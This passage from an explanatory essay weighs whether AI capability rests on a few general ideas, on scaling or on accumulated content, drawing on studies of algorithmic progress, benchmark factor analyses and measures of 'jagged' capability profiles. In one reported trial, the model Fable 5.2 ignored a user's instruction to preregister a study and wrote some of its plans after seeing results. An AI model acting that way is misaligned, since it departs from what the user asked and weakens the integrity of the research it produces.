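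Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives more weight to small discoveries. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, he wrote that leading companies regularly find compute multipliers, many of about 1.2, some of about 2 and a few of about 10. He guessed that together they multiply effective compute by about 4 each year. Byrnes suspects this estimate counts some hardware gains twice. But Amodei can see unpublished methods that outside studies leave out, so small improvements may contribute more than the published record shows.

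### Is reasoning a new insight?

Training models to reason at length through reinforcement learning is the best candidate for a major idea since 2017. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training computation. Forethought thinks this kind of training has probably produced the largest single leap of the last few years. Gundlach and colleagues leave it out because their study covers only pretraining and stops in 2023.

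Reasoning training builds on older ideas. Reinforcement learning is much older than the transformer, and researchers prompted models to write out their steps before they trained them to do so. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. That fits Patel's point that reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward. If training samples answers in groups of 16, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will produce at least one correct answer in only 0.16 percent of groups, compared with 81 percent for a model that succeeds once in ten attempts.

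Beren Millidge therefore argues, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that the success of reinforcement learning was also in large part a data breakthrough, because pretraining supplied those first successes. Byrnes adds that some researchers claim equally good results from other training methods. If they are right, the important step was letting a model work at length before answering, and reinforcement learning is one of several ways to train a model to do that.

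Reasoning training still meets the definition of an insight used here, since one method improves performance in mathematics, code and science. Like the transformer, it combined older techniques in a way that worked. It counts against a strict scaling view that pretraining alone would be enough, though Branwen had expected reinforcement learning to play a part.

DeepSeek's use of the idea looks more like the content view. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding, tool use and following instructions, and rewarded each by criteria suited to its field. It then had a single model write answers and trained it to match the probabilities the specialists gave each token.

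### Has the core program stayed short?

Phuong and Hutter described a GPT-style model and its training in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. DeepSeek-V4 would take more lines, but most of its new parts need only a few equations each. The surrounding software is far larger. DeepSeek wrote special chip code, divided the model among many processors, stored attention data on disk and built systems that let reinforcement learning continue after a machine fails.

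We can decide which of these additions count as ideas about intelligence by asking what a developer would drop if hardware were free and unlimited. The developer would drop four-bit weights, compressed attention, most of the special chip code and probably the mixture of experts. These make the program longer without showing that intelligence needs more ideas, but they still matter for capability. Patel and Han argue that much model research was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, a benefit that isn't captured by its effect on efficiency at a fixed size.

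Reproducing older capabilities has become much cheaper. Andrej Karpathy's open project nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes's rough breakdown of this 600-fold fall attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to better-optimised code and 8 to better data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, but they show that a modest gain from algorithms is compatible with a very large fall in cost.

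Current systems look much more complex on the 2017 measure that counts training data as well as code. Agent software also adds to the total. Its basic loop, in which a model issues a command, reads the result and continues, counts as one general idea because it is short and works in any field. Instructions and tools written for a particular job count as content, as do the problems and automatic tests that developers prepare for reinforcement learning.

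Developers would still need that material if hardware were free, and much of it is expensive. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. The 2017 measure discounts easily obtained data, which is reasonable for ordinary web text but not for problems that experts are paid to write.

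## Do abilities rise together across models?

If intelligence rests on a few general ideas, using those ideas better should improve many abilities at once, whereas if it consists mostly of separate skills, a developer could make a model better at law without making it better at chemistry. Leaderboards now list the scores of hundreds of models on the same tests, and researchers have begun to study these scores with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. Scores on different tests do rise together across models, but that could happen even if the models had no shared underlying ability.

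### How factor analysis works

The analysis starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The scores in this example are invented.

| Model | Released | Law | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 35 | 18 |
| B | 2023 | 35 | 46 |
| C | 2024 | 45 | 54 |
| D | 2025 | 65 | 82 |

The correlation between two tests is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they show no such trend and −1 when they lie on a falling one. Here it is 0.90. After putting the tests on a common scale, the analyst looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is the first principal component. When p tests all correlate at r, its share of the total variation is

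(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

For law and chemistry, that is (1 + 0.90)/2, or 95 percent. For 12 tests that correlate at 0.5, it would be 54 percent.

Factor analysis in the strict sense uses only the *common variance*, the variation that tests share, and excludes whatever is peculiar to each test, such as confusing wording. A general factor is one that all the tests depend on and that accounts for much of their correlation. To decide how many factors to keep, many researchers use *parallel analysis*, in which they generate random tables the same size as the real one and keep only factors stronger than those found in the random tables.

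In 1904, Charles Spearman found that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain the correlations. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, with this general factor accounting for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in scores. Both figures are usually higher for language models.

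### One factor, three or eight?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their statistical model fitted poorly, which they had expected because they studied only 29 language models. Ilić and Gignac removed near copies from a set of 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, leaving 591. They expected separate factors like those in theories of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they could not make that structure fit and settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

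Kearns used a later version of the same leaderboard and 19 kinds of task from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed much more recent models and cited a 2026 study in which Maimon and colleagues found eight factors.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | One general, one smaller |
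| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | Five |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | – | Eight |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | One |

These counts conflict less than they seem to because, as Zhu points out, the number of factors depends on the rule for keeping them as well as on the data. Maimon and colleagues kept every factor that explained more variance than an average single test does, and also set a target for the total variance explained. On Zhu's data, parallel analysis gives one factor and another common criterion gives four, but neither number measures how many ideas are behind the models.

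### Zhu's study of current models

Zhu copied the leaderboard of the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis in July 2026. It listed 421 model configurations with scores on enough of the 12 benchmarks, and 96 had all 12 scores. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as its level of reasoning effort, so some models appear more than once. Eight benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The other four imitate paid work, including banking procedures and tasks an agent carries out on a computer.

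Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. For 12 tests with that average, the formula above gives a first component that explains 81 percent of the variance, and Zhu measured 79.4 percent. Only this component was stronger than random data would produce. A single factor would account for all the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first was, and found that it accounted for 74.5 percent of the common variance.

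Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then subtracted each benchmark's trend over time and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points, to 59.6 percent, just short of the 15-point drop Zhu had set in advance as the test for a date effect. The estimate is very uncertain: the 95 percent interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Counting each model only once gave a larger drop of 24.1 points. Parallel analysis still kept one factor after the date adjustment.

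Zhu also tested whether several factors predict benchmark scores better than a single number does. The test hid each benchmark in turn, summarised the other 11, and used the summary to predict the hidden scores. For the four work benchmarks, a plain average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. This gain was small but statistically clear with linear methods, whereas the plain average did better on all four benchmarks with methods that use decision trees.

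The linear methods were more accurate overall, so their result deserves more weight. But the 11 visible benchmarks included the other three work benchmarks, and the factors also improved predictions of the eight academic ones. The test therefore shows that a single number misses some information, but it doesn't show that paid work requires a separate ability. The single number is still a very good summary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relies on the same regularity to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale.

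### Unrelated skills that improve every year

Zhu acknowledges that strong positive correlations fit several capabilities improving together as well as they fit a single capability. In the invented table, law and chemistry scores are related only because both rise over time. The law trend starts at 30 and rises 10 points a year, and the chemistry trend starts at 20 and rises 20 points a year. Subtracting those trends leaves 5, −5, −5 and 5 for law and −2, 6, −6 and 2 for chemistry. The correlation between these remainders is zero, so the original correlation of 0.90 came entirely from the trends.

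Growing budgets can produce such trends, and budget differences can produce correlations even among models released in the same month. A strong correlation across a whole leaderboard is therefore poor evidence against the content view, which predicts weak correlations only among models with similar budgets.

Kearns tried to remove the effect of model size. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve relating scores to the number of parameters, then correlated the variation in scores that the curves didn't explain. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Kearns concludes that the general factor is a proxy for scale.

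That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A correlation of 0.48 is about as high as the average correlation between human mental tests, and parameter count explained less than half of the variation in Kearns's largest factor. His other evidence is that this factor, which held 72 percent of the common variance, was replaced by three factors with 41, 36 and 14 percent in a model that took size into account. But that model also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits of each test. Rescaling without any information about size gave nearly the same result, with the three largest factors holding 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

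Parameter count is also only part of a model's budget, since two models of the same size can have trained on very different amounts of text. Some of the remaining 0.48 may therefore still reflect differences in budget. For the 58 models whose training computation Zhu knew, adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and computation lowered it by only 9.3. The share is a ratio, and the second adjustment may have shrunk the other factors more, so the smaller drop doesn't show that computation strengthens the general factor.

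Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied a similar date adjustment to the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. All the correlations stayed positive. Together with Kearns's result, this is mild evidence against the content view's prediction. The evidence would be stronger if any of these studies had compared models with the same total budget.

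### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer thinks the general factor has declined as developers have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92 percent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among four models released after reasoning training arrived in September 2024. Krakauer accepts that four models are far too few to establish a decline. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, which left little variation to correlate. Zhu's 2026 data, which include many reasoning models and harder tests, still have one dominant factor.

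For his second piece of evidence, Krakauer removed the first component and correlated the remainders. Most of the correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one. But much of this result follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to almost zero. If some are positive, others must be negative, which forces the average correlation to about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whatever the models are like.

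Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53). These could be two real groups of skills, one for long reasoning and one for routine procedures. But the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in one group of models to 0.13 in the next, and the groups had only eight and seven models.

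### The parallel with human IQ

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what a general factor means. Krakauer separates the claim that a single number summarises the scores well from the claim that something in the mind, such as faster processing or a particular brain network, causes the scores to rise together. People often confuse the two, but in several theories the first is true and the second is false.

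In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test samples many small, independent abilities. Suppose there are 100 such abilities and two tests each use 60 at random. The tests will share about 36, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even though none of the abilities is general. Tests of law and chemistry also overlap, since both require reading English, following instructions and keeping track of several conditions. If Thomson's account applies to language models, then on the content view we should expect a fairly strong general factor whenever tests overlap this much, even among models with equal budgets.

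According to another theory, *mutualism*, abilities correlate because they help one another develop. Hanson gave this as one reason for IQ correlations, along with mating between similar people and a general resource in brain chemistry. Each explanation has a counterpart in AI.

| Why human abilities might correlate | Counterpart in language models |
|---|---|
| People with different strengths have children together | A rich developer buys good data for every field |
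| Tests use many of the same small abilities | Tests use the same vocabulary, formats and arithmetic |
| Abilities help one another develop | Training in one field improves another |
| The brain has a general resource | The model has more parameters or computing power |
| One mechanism does the thinking in every field | One learned way of reasoning works in every field |

Hanson's point about mating most resembles the objection about budgets, because both describe separate strengths ending up in the same person or model. This kind of explanation is easier to accept for models than for people, since a developer with more money can buy more of everything. Only the explanation in the last row requires a common mechanism for reasoning, although training in one field could also help in another by building such a mechanism.

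Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement. Either could make scores rise together, just as a student can do well in every exam by studying hard in every subject or by being able to work out unfamiliar problems. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers can measure how broadly a system performs without assuming that a single inner property produces the breadth. They also show that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is an exception to the general pattern, but it covers only a few models, and voters may not prefer the more capable model's answer.

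As with IQ tests, the scores reflect only differences between the test-takers, and nearly every model on these leaderboards is a transformer trained on human text. If every developer used the same learning algorithm and differed only in training data, abilities might correlate weakly even though one idea was responsible for all of them. The strength of the general factor is therefore weak evidence of how much intelligence depends on the ideas that all transformers share.

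### What the tests leave out

The result also depends on which tests are chosen. Ilić and Gignac picked theirs to match four of the roughly 16 broad abilities in a leading theory of human intelligence, and included none for visual processing, short-term memory or processing speed. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because requiring it would have removed at least 30 of the 96 configurations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, a 2026 factor analysis of 156 models, found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the total variance on ten popular benchmarks, and concluded that many of these benchmarks measure nearly the same thing.

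Developers also see the popular benchmarks and train with them in mind. People usually don't spend months preparing for an IQ test, but a company may work on a dozen well-known benchmarks at once. Scores on those benchmarks would then rise together, while abilities that nobody measures might not.

None of these studies includes a physical task such as folding laundry. Most language models cannot control a robot, so they would all score zero, and a test on which every model gets the same score cannot correlate with any other test. Adding specialised systems would weaken the pattern further, since a system like AlphaZero would score near the top in chess and at the bottom in law. The general factor describes how language models differ on written and computer-based tasks, where all three views expect these models to be strongest.

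### Separating a common cause from a common mechanism

More leaderboard data alone would not show whether abilities rise together because of shared budgets or because one mechanism serves them all. Krakauer suggests checking whether the same benchmarks stay grouped in successive generations of models. If they do, he would attribute the groups to how the models compute. But the groups could also persist because developers keep using similar mixtures of data.

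Researchers could learn more by training many models with the same computation and data but different learning methods, then seeing which abilities change. If one mechanism matters everywhere, a better method should improve performance in law, chemistry and code together. The Olmo Hybrid comparison came close to this design, and after pretraining the hybrid was better than the transformer at mathematics but worse at code. One pair of models proves very little, but dozens of pairs would give a correlation that differences in computation and data could not explain.

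Varying the data while holding computation fixed is harder to interpret. More text about law leaves less room for chemistry, so the two abilities could correlate negatively even if they shared a mechanism. A better experiment would replace text about a third subject with text about law and keep the amount of chemistry text the same. If the model improved at chemistry, the law text must have taught it something that both fields use.

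Kearns suggests a more direct approach, intervening on the parts of a trained network that seem to produce an ability. Suppose researchers disable the parts a model relies on for difficult legal reasoning. If its performance in chemistry and programming falls as much as its performance in law, the three abilities probably depend on the same parts. The researchers would have to check that the model could still read and answer easy questions in each field, because damage to its English would also lower every score.

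## How uneven are the capabilities of current models?

Language models can rank in the same order on nearly every test and still each have a *jagged profile*, meaning that they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find similar or easier. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy observed in *Jagged Intelligence*, a short post from July 2024, that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models could recognise thousands of species of dogs and flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped.

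Karpathy presented "jagged intelligence" as his own coinage, but the adjective was slightly older. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a 2023 paper about a "jagged technological frontier". Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship and a co-author of the paper, pointed this out three minutes after Karpathy's post. Karpathy replied that he might have seen the phrase before.

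Karpathy contrasted models with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities, he wrote, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. This contrast is only partly right, because models' scores also rise together from one release to the next, and correlate even more strongly than people's. The difference is that a model can be much worse at some tasks than its ability at others would suggest. A teenager who can do calculus can almost certainly count the letters in a word, but in 2024 nobody could assume that of a model.

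### Consistent rankings and uneven levels

This example, with invented scores, shows how models can rank consistently and still be jagged.

| | Law | Chemistry | Recalling last week's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Model B | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| Model C | 90 | 80 | 15 |
| Typical adult | 40 | 30 | 90 |

Across the three models, every pair of tests has a correlation of 1, so a single factor accounts for all the differences between the models. Yet each model is far above the adult in law and chemistry and far below in recall. Adding 80 points to every model's recall score would close that gap and leave all the correlations unchanged. Correlations depend only on how the models differ from one another, not on how their scores compare with people's, which determines whether a profile is jagged. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with any profile, so researchers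 have to measure the profile separately.

### Ten abilities, equally weighted

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human tests. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the total score.

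| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seventeen of the 30 points GPT-5 gained came from three abilities on which GPT-4 had scored zero: solving unfamiliar problems, vision, and hearing and speech. Three other abilities did not improve, including retrieval, which includes not making things up, and storing long-term memories, on which both models scored zero.

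Storage means taking in new information from recent experience and keeping it. The tests include retelling a story after a delay, and applying a user's correction in later sessions without a reminder. A language model can use anything in its input text, much as a person uses working memory. But its parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, so it keeps nothing from the text once the text is gone. Software can save notes and give them to the model later, but the model has to reread them each time.

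The total depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else. If the first three abilities counted for half of the total, GPT-5 would score 68 percent instead of 57. Equal weighting suits a measure of breadth, but no theory of intelligence requires speed or hearing to count for a tenth of the total.

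Each ability can also earn at most ten points. A model that proves new theorems gets the same ten for mathematics as one that can do calculus reliably, so the score reflects how far a model's weaknesses have shrunk but not how strong its best abilities are. Hendrycks and colleagues set this limit because they wanted to measure human-level ability, not the combined expertise of everyone. They also left out physical skills and specified tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. Developers therefore can't train on the exact questions, but two testers could give the same model different scores.

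Tests made for people can also overestimate a model's abilities. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out that psychological tests are usually short and that models' training data probably included the same or similar questions. A model might pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs by matching familiar stories, then fail on an unfamiliar story.

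### An index of jaggedness

Hendrycks and colleagues measure how close a model comes to a human standard. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure the unevenness itself. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores:

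z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one superhuman result can't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z values. It is zero for a system that is better than people by the same margin on every task, or worse by the same margin on every task.

The worked example uses two Google Gemini models and two tests: a mathematics competition marked out of 15 and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

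| | Mathematics score | z | Puzzle score | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tests, J is half the distance between the z values, so Gemini 2.5 Pro gets (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or 1.50. The next model improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics, and its J was lower.

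Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration, but it also shows a problem with the method. Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room left to improve in mathematics, so the index was bound to fall as its puzzle score rose. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z values of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, even though neither test would show any weakness. The two tests also use different human groups for comparison. The mathematics average comes from experts, and a comparison with ordinary adults would make the mathematics peak higher.

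### Six systems with a similar profile

Prunty and colleagues measured the capability profiles of six systems from Google and OpenAI without giving them tests made for people. They assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate how much each question demanded of various mental capabilities, from 0 to 5. They discarded two capabilities on which the ratings disagreed too often and merged the other 16 into eight groups. They then used a statistical model to estimate each system's capabilities from the questions it got right and wrong.

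The statistical model treats a system's weakest relevant capability as a bottleneck. The margin for each capability is the system's level minus the question's demand. If we set the constant for overall difficulty to zero, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + average of e^(−margin))

Suppose a question requires level 2 in both factual knowledge and keeping track of objects. The six systems average 5.59 in knowledge and 0.29 in tracking objects, so the margins are 3.59 and −1.71. The exponentials of the negated margins are 0.03 and 5.53, which average 2.78, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.78), or 26 percent. If knowledge could fully make up for weak object tracking, the average margin of 0.94 would give a 72 percent chance.

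As in the invented table, all six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses but different overall levels. They were strongest in factual knowledge, social understanding and language, and weakest in planning (1.99), working out how to use things to reach a goal (1.22) and keeping track of objects (0.29). The averages for the eight capabilities spanned more than five points, while the systems' overall levels ranged only from about 2.6 to 3.7.

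The similarity comes partly from the method. All six systems took the same test with the same ratings, so if the ratings understate how hard the questions about objects are, every system will look weak there. Prunty and colleagues also say that a level 4 demand on one capability does not necessarily equal a level 4 demand on another. The raw scores were much less uneven. The systems correctly answered 59 percent of the questions that needed factual knowledge and 46 percent of those that involved tracking objects.

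The study also did not include the strongest models of autumn 2026. Its best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already improved greatly at planning, with a level of 4.25 against 2.37 for the next best, but reasoning about objects and how to use them remained among its weakest capabilities. One weakness can evidently shrink while related ones remain, which fits the content view's expectation that developers fill gaps one at a time.

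### How the gaps had changed by November 2026

Mollick returned to the subject in November 2026 in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, after getting early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. By this standard he called the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He thought the remaining gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations.

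He asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. Fable read the code of two programs that controlled the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

Another task was to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick checked the resulting website himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. Fable also explained the effect of a poem's rhythm or wording without accounting for what Auden had said about it. Each fix took minutes, but Fable had not detected any of these problems itself. Mollick could not always tell whether the model lacked taste or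 he had failed to say what he wanted.

The third example is less ambiguous. Asked for original research on entrepreneurship, Fable found that company registrations rose about 17 percent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17 percent when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the research design was clever and better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. The length may be a matter of taste, but Fable also failed to follow his instruction to preregister the study, which means putting the hypothesis and methods on record before seeing results. It kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results.

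These trials come from one person, Mollick, who did not run them as a controlled experiment. He also stopped a fourth task, launching a business, before finding out whether the model could run one. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a commentary on Mollick's essay, found the demonstration convincing but could not repeat it because he could not afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes.

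In 2024, Karpathy thought the biggest gap was "cognitive self-knowledge", a model's sense of what it does and doesn't know. There are signs of progress on that too. One Useful Thing's *The Overhang* (September 2026) describes how Fable 5.1 reconstructed the writer Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues. The model placed about 5,000 books and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown. The post doesn't report how often those labels were right.

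The table compares the reported weaknesses with the later evidence.

| Weakness | When reported | Later evidence | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple slips, such as miscounting letters | 2024 | Mollick no longer sees them as the main problem | Largely closed in ordinary use |
| Visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 type | Gemini 2.5 Pro, below the human average | Gemini 3 Pro scored above it | Closed |
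| School and university mathematics | GPT-4, 4 points of 10 | GPT-5 got all 10 | Closed |
| Making things up | GPT-5, no better than GPT-4 on retrieval | No major errors found in the Auden website | Smaller, but one website is thin evidence |
| Planning | Six systems in Prunty and colleagues' study | The best of the six was far ahead of the rest | Shrinking |
| Reasoning about objects | The same six systems | Still weak in the best of them | Not shown to have closed |
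| Storing long-term memories | GPT-4 and GPT-5, zero | Fable 5.2's tasks did not test it | Not shown to have closed |
| Taste, cutting and noticing its own mistakes | Fable 5.2 | – | Open |

### Is a component missing?

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, says the unevenness arguably comes from how language models learn. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she writes that people actively seek information, intervene in the world, have bodies and care what happens to them, while a language model passively predicts the next token. She also cites Sutskever's complaint that models generalise poorly, which he called a fundamental problem.

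If she is right, the scaling view is wrong, because a larger model trained the same way would keep the same kind of weakness. Her argument gives less support to the idea that a single insight is missing, because a body, curiosity and concern for consequences are several things, and evolution may have needed much detail to produce each of them. Many of her examples are old. They include GPT-4's much worse results on programming problems published after its training data ended, and mathematics tests that researchers at Apple ran in 2025. She wrote in June 2026 that puzzling failures had not gone away, but these examples can't show how common they still are.

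*Continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, is a more specific candidate. It corresponds closely to the ability on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero, and it could also explain some of what Mollick saw. A human assistant who is told that a website is joyless will probably make the next one livelier, and after a few years of such remarks will have better judgement in general. A saved note about Mollick's preferences would help a model make the next website livelier, but it probably wouldn't improve the model's general judgement.

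A method that let a model learn safely and quickly from each day's work would count as an insight, because it would help in every field. Weak memory is therefore the best evidence in the measured profiles for the missing-insight version. But memory may still come from many modest additions, such as better notes, better search through them and occasional retraining, as the content view would predict.

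### Uneven data and rewards

A different explanation is that models are good at whatever their developers could supply examples and tests for. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* divides problems into those with clear boundaries and checkable answers, such as finding a cube root, and vague ones, such as how to live a good life. The essay acknowledges that models have learned to count the r's in "strawberry" but argues that the hole in their abilities is as big as it was in 2022. It also suggests that psychologists keep finding a general factor because every intelligence test consists of questions with checkable answers.

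The pattern in Mollick's trials fits this fairly well. Fable did best when it could run code or check a claim against a source, and worst when the task required deciding that a page was dull or an analysis unnecessary. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may make capabilities more uneven by pushing models towards particular goals. They also suggest that more varied pretraining data may make capabilities more even, but they tested neither idea.

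*Infinite midwit* goes too far in saying that the second kind of intelligence can't be trained. Developers already train models on people's preferences between answers, which is a crude way of teaching taste. And if nobody can verify the answers to vague questions, it is hard to know that models have made no progress on them since 2022. Mollick thought he saw a kind of judgement and creativity in GPT-6 Astra's work on film trailers and games.

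This explanation favours the content view, since each gap would need its own examples or rewards. An advocate of scaling can accept much of it and reply that a single training method uses all of those examples and rewards. The scaling view would be weaker if rewarding good judgement in one field, such as editing, turned out not to improve judgement in another, such as research design.

### People as the yardstick

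Some of the unevenness comes from using people as the standard. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an inherently anthropocentric concept. Individual people, and even the average person, have uneven skills, but a system with the same peaks and valleys counts as smooth by definition. If we used a language model as the baseline, people would look jagged, because they would be very good at remembering last week but very bad at naming thousands of species or reading a library in an afternoon.

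The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are superhuman in some areas and far worse than people in others. Schneider uses the idea to criticise the assumption that AI will progress from narrow ability to human level and then to superintelligence. If AI doesn't develop in that order, a model's failure at something easy for people is weak evidence that it lacks intelligence or a principle the brain uses.

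How easy people find a task may also be a poor guide to how simple it is. In 1988, Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning took less computation than basic perception. If perception feels effortless because it evolved over such a long time, an "easy" task may depend on a large store of inherited detail. That would support the content view and explain why AI systems were uneven long before transformers.

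The human standard is hard to avoid even for researchers who try. Prunty and colleagues' ratings do not depend on human scores, but the researchers chose the levels partly by guessing what share of people would have each one.

This objection doesn't excuse every failure. In one of the Apple researchers' problems, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because their size is irrelevant. A system that solves the problem without the remark about size, but fails when someone adds it, is unreliable by any standard. To find out whether current models still have this weakness, researchers would need to test them on many pairs of equivalent questions, but wouldn't need human scores for comparison.

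### Gaps that closed without a new architecture

Several gaps in the table closed within one or two model generations. Outsiders can't rule out an unpublished architecture change, but the designs that developers disclose are still mostly transformers or hybrids. This progress counts against any claim that letter counting, visual puzzles or university mathematics needed an undiscovered idea. It is only mild evidence against the missing-insight version, which also predicts success on tasks like these.

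Whether this evidence favours scaling or content depends on how the gaps closed. Miscounted letters became a well-known embarrassment, so developers had good reason to train against them. Vision and hearing presumably improved because developers trained models on pictures and sound. Both cases seem to support the content view. The rise from 0 to 7 points on unfamiliar problems fits that view less well, because it probably owes something to reasoning training, which is one general method. The keyboard games also suggest that skills carry over to a device nobody had written instructions for, though reading code is one of the things models have practised most.

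To test the two views, researchers could record a hundred weaknesses in private and a hundred in public, then test later models on both sets. The private weaknesses should shrink about as fast as the public ones if general ability is driving the improvement, but more slowly if developers are fixing weaknesses one by one. Long-term memory would need a different test, because everyone already knows models are weak at it. If a new way of learning from experience fixed that weakness, and models then also became better at tracking objects and judging their own drafts without new data for either, that would be the strongest evidence so far for the missing-insight version.

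## Do skills depend on having the right training data?

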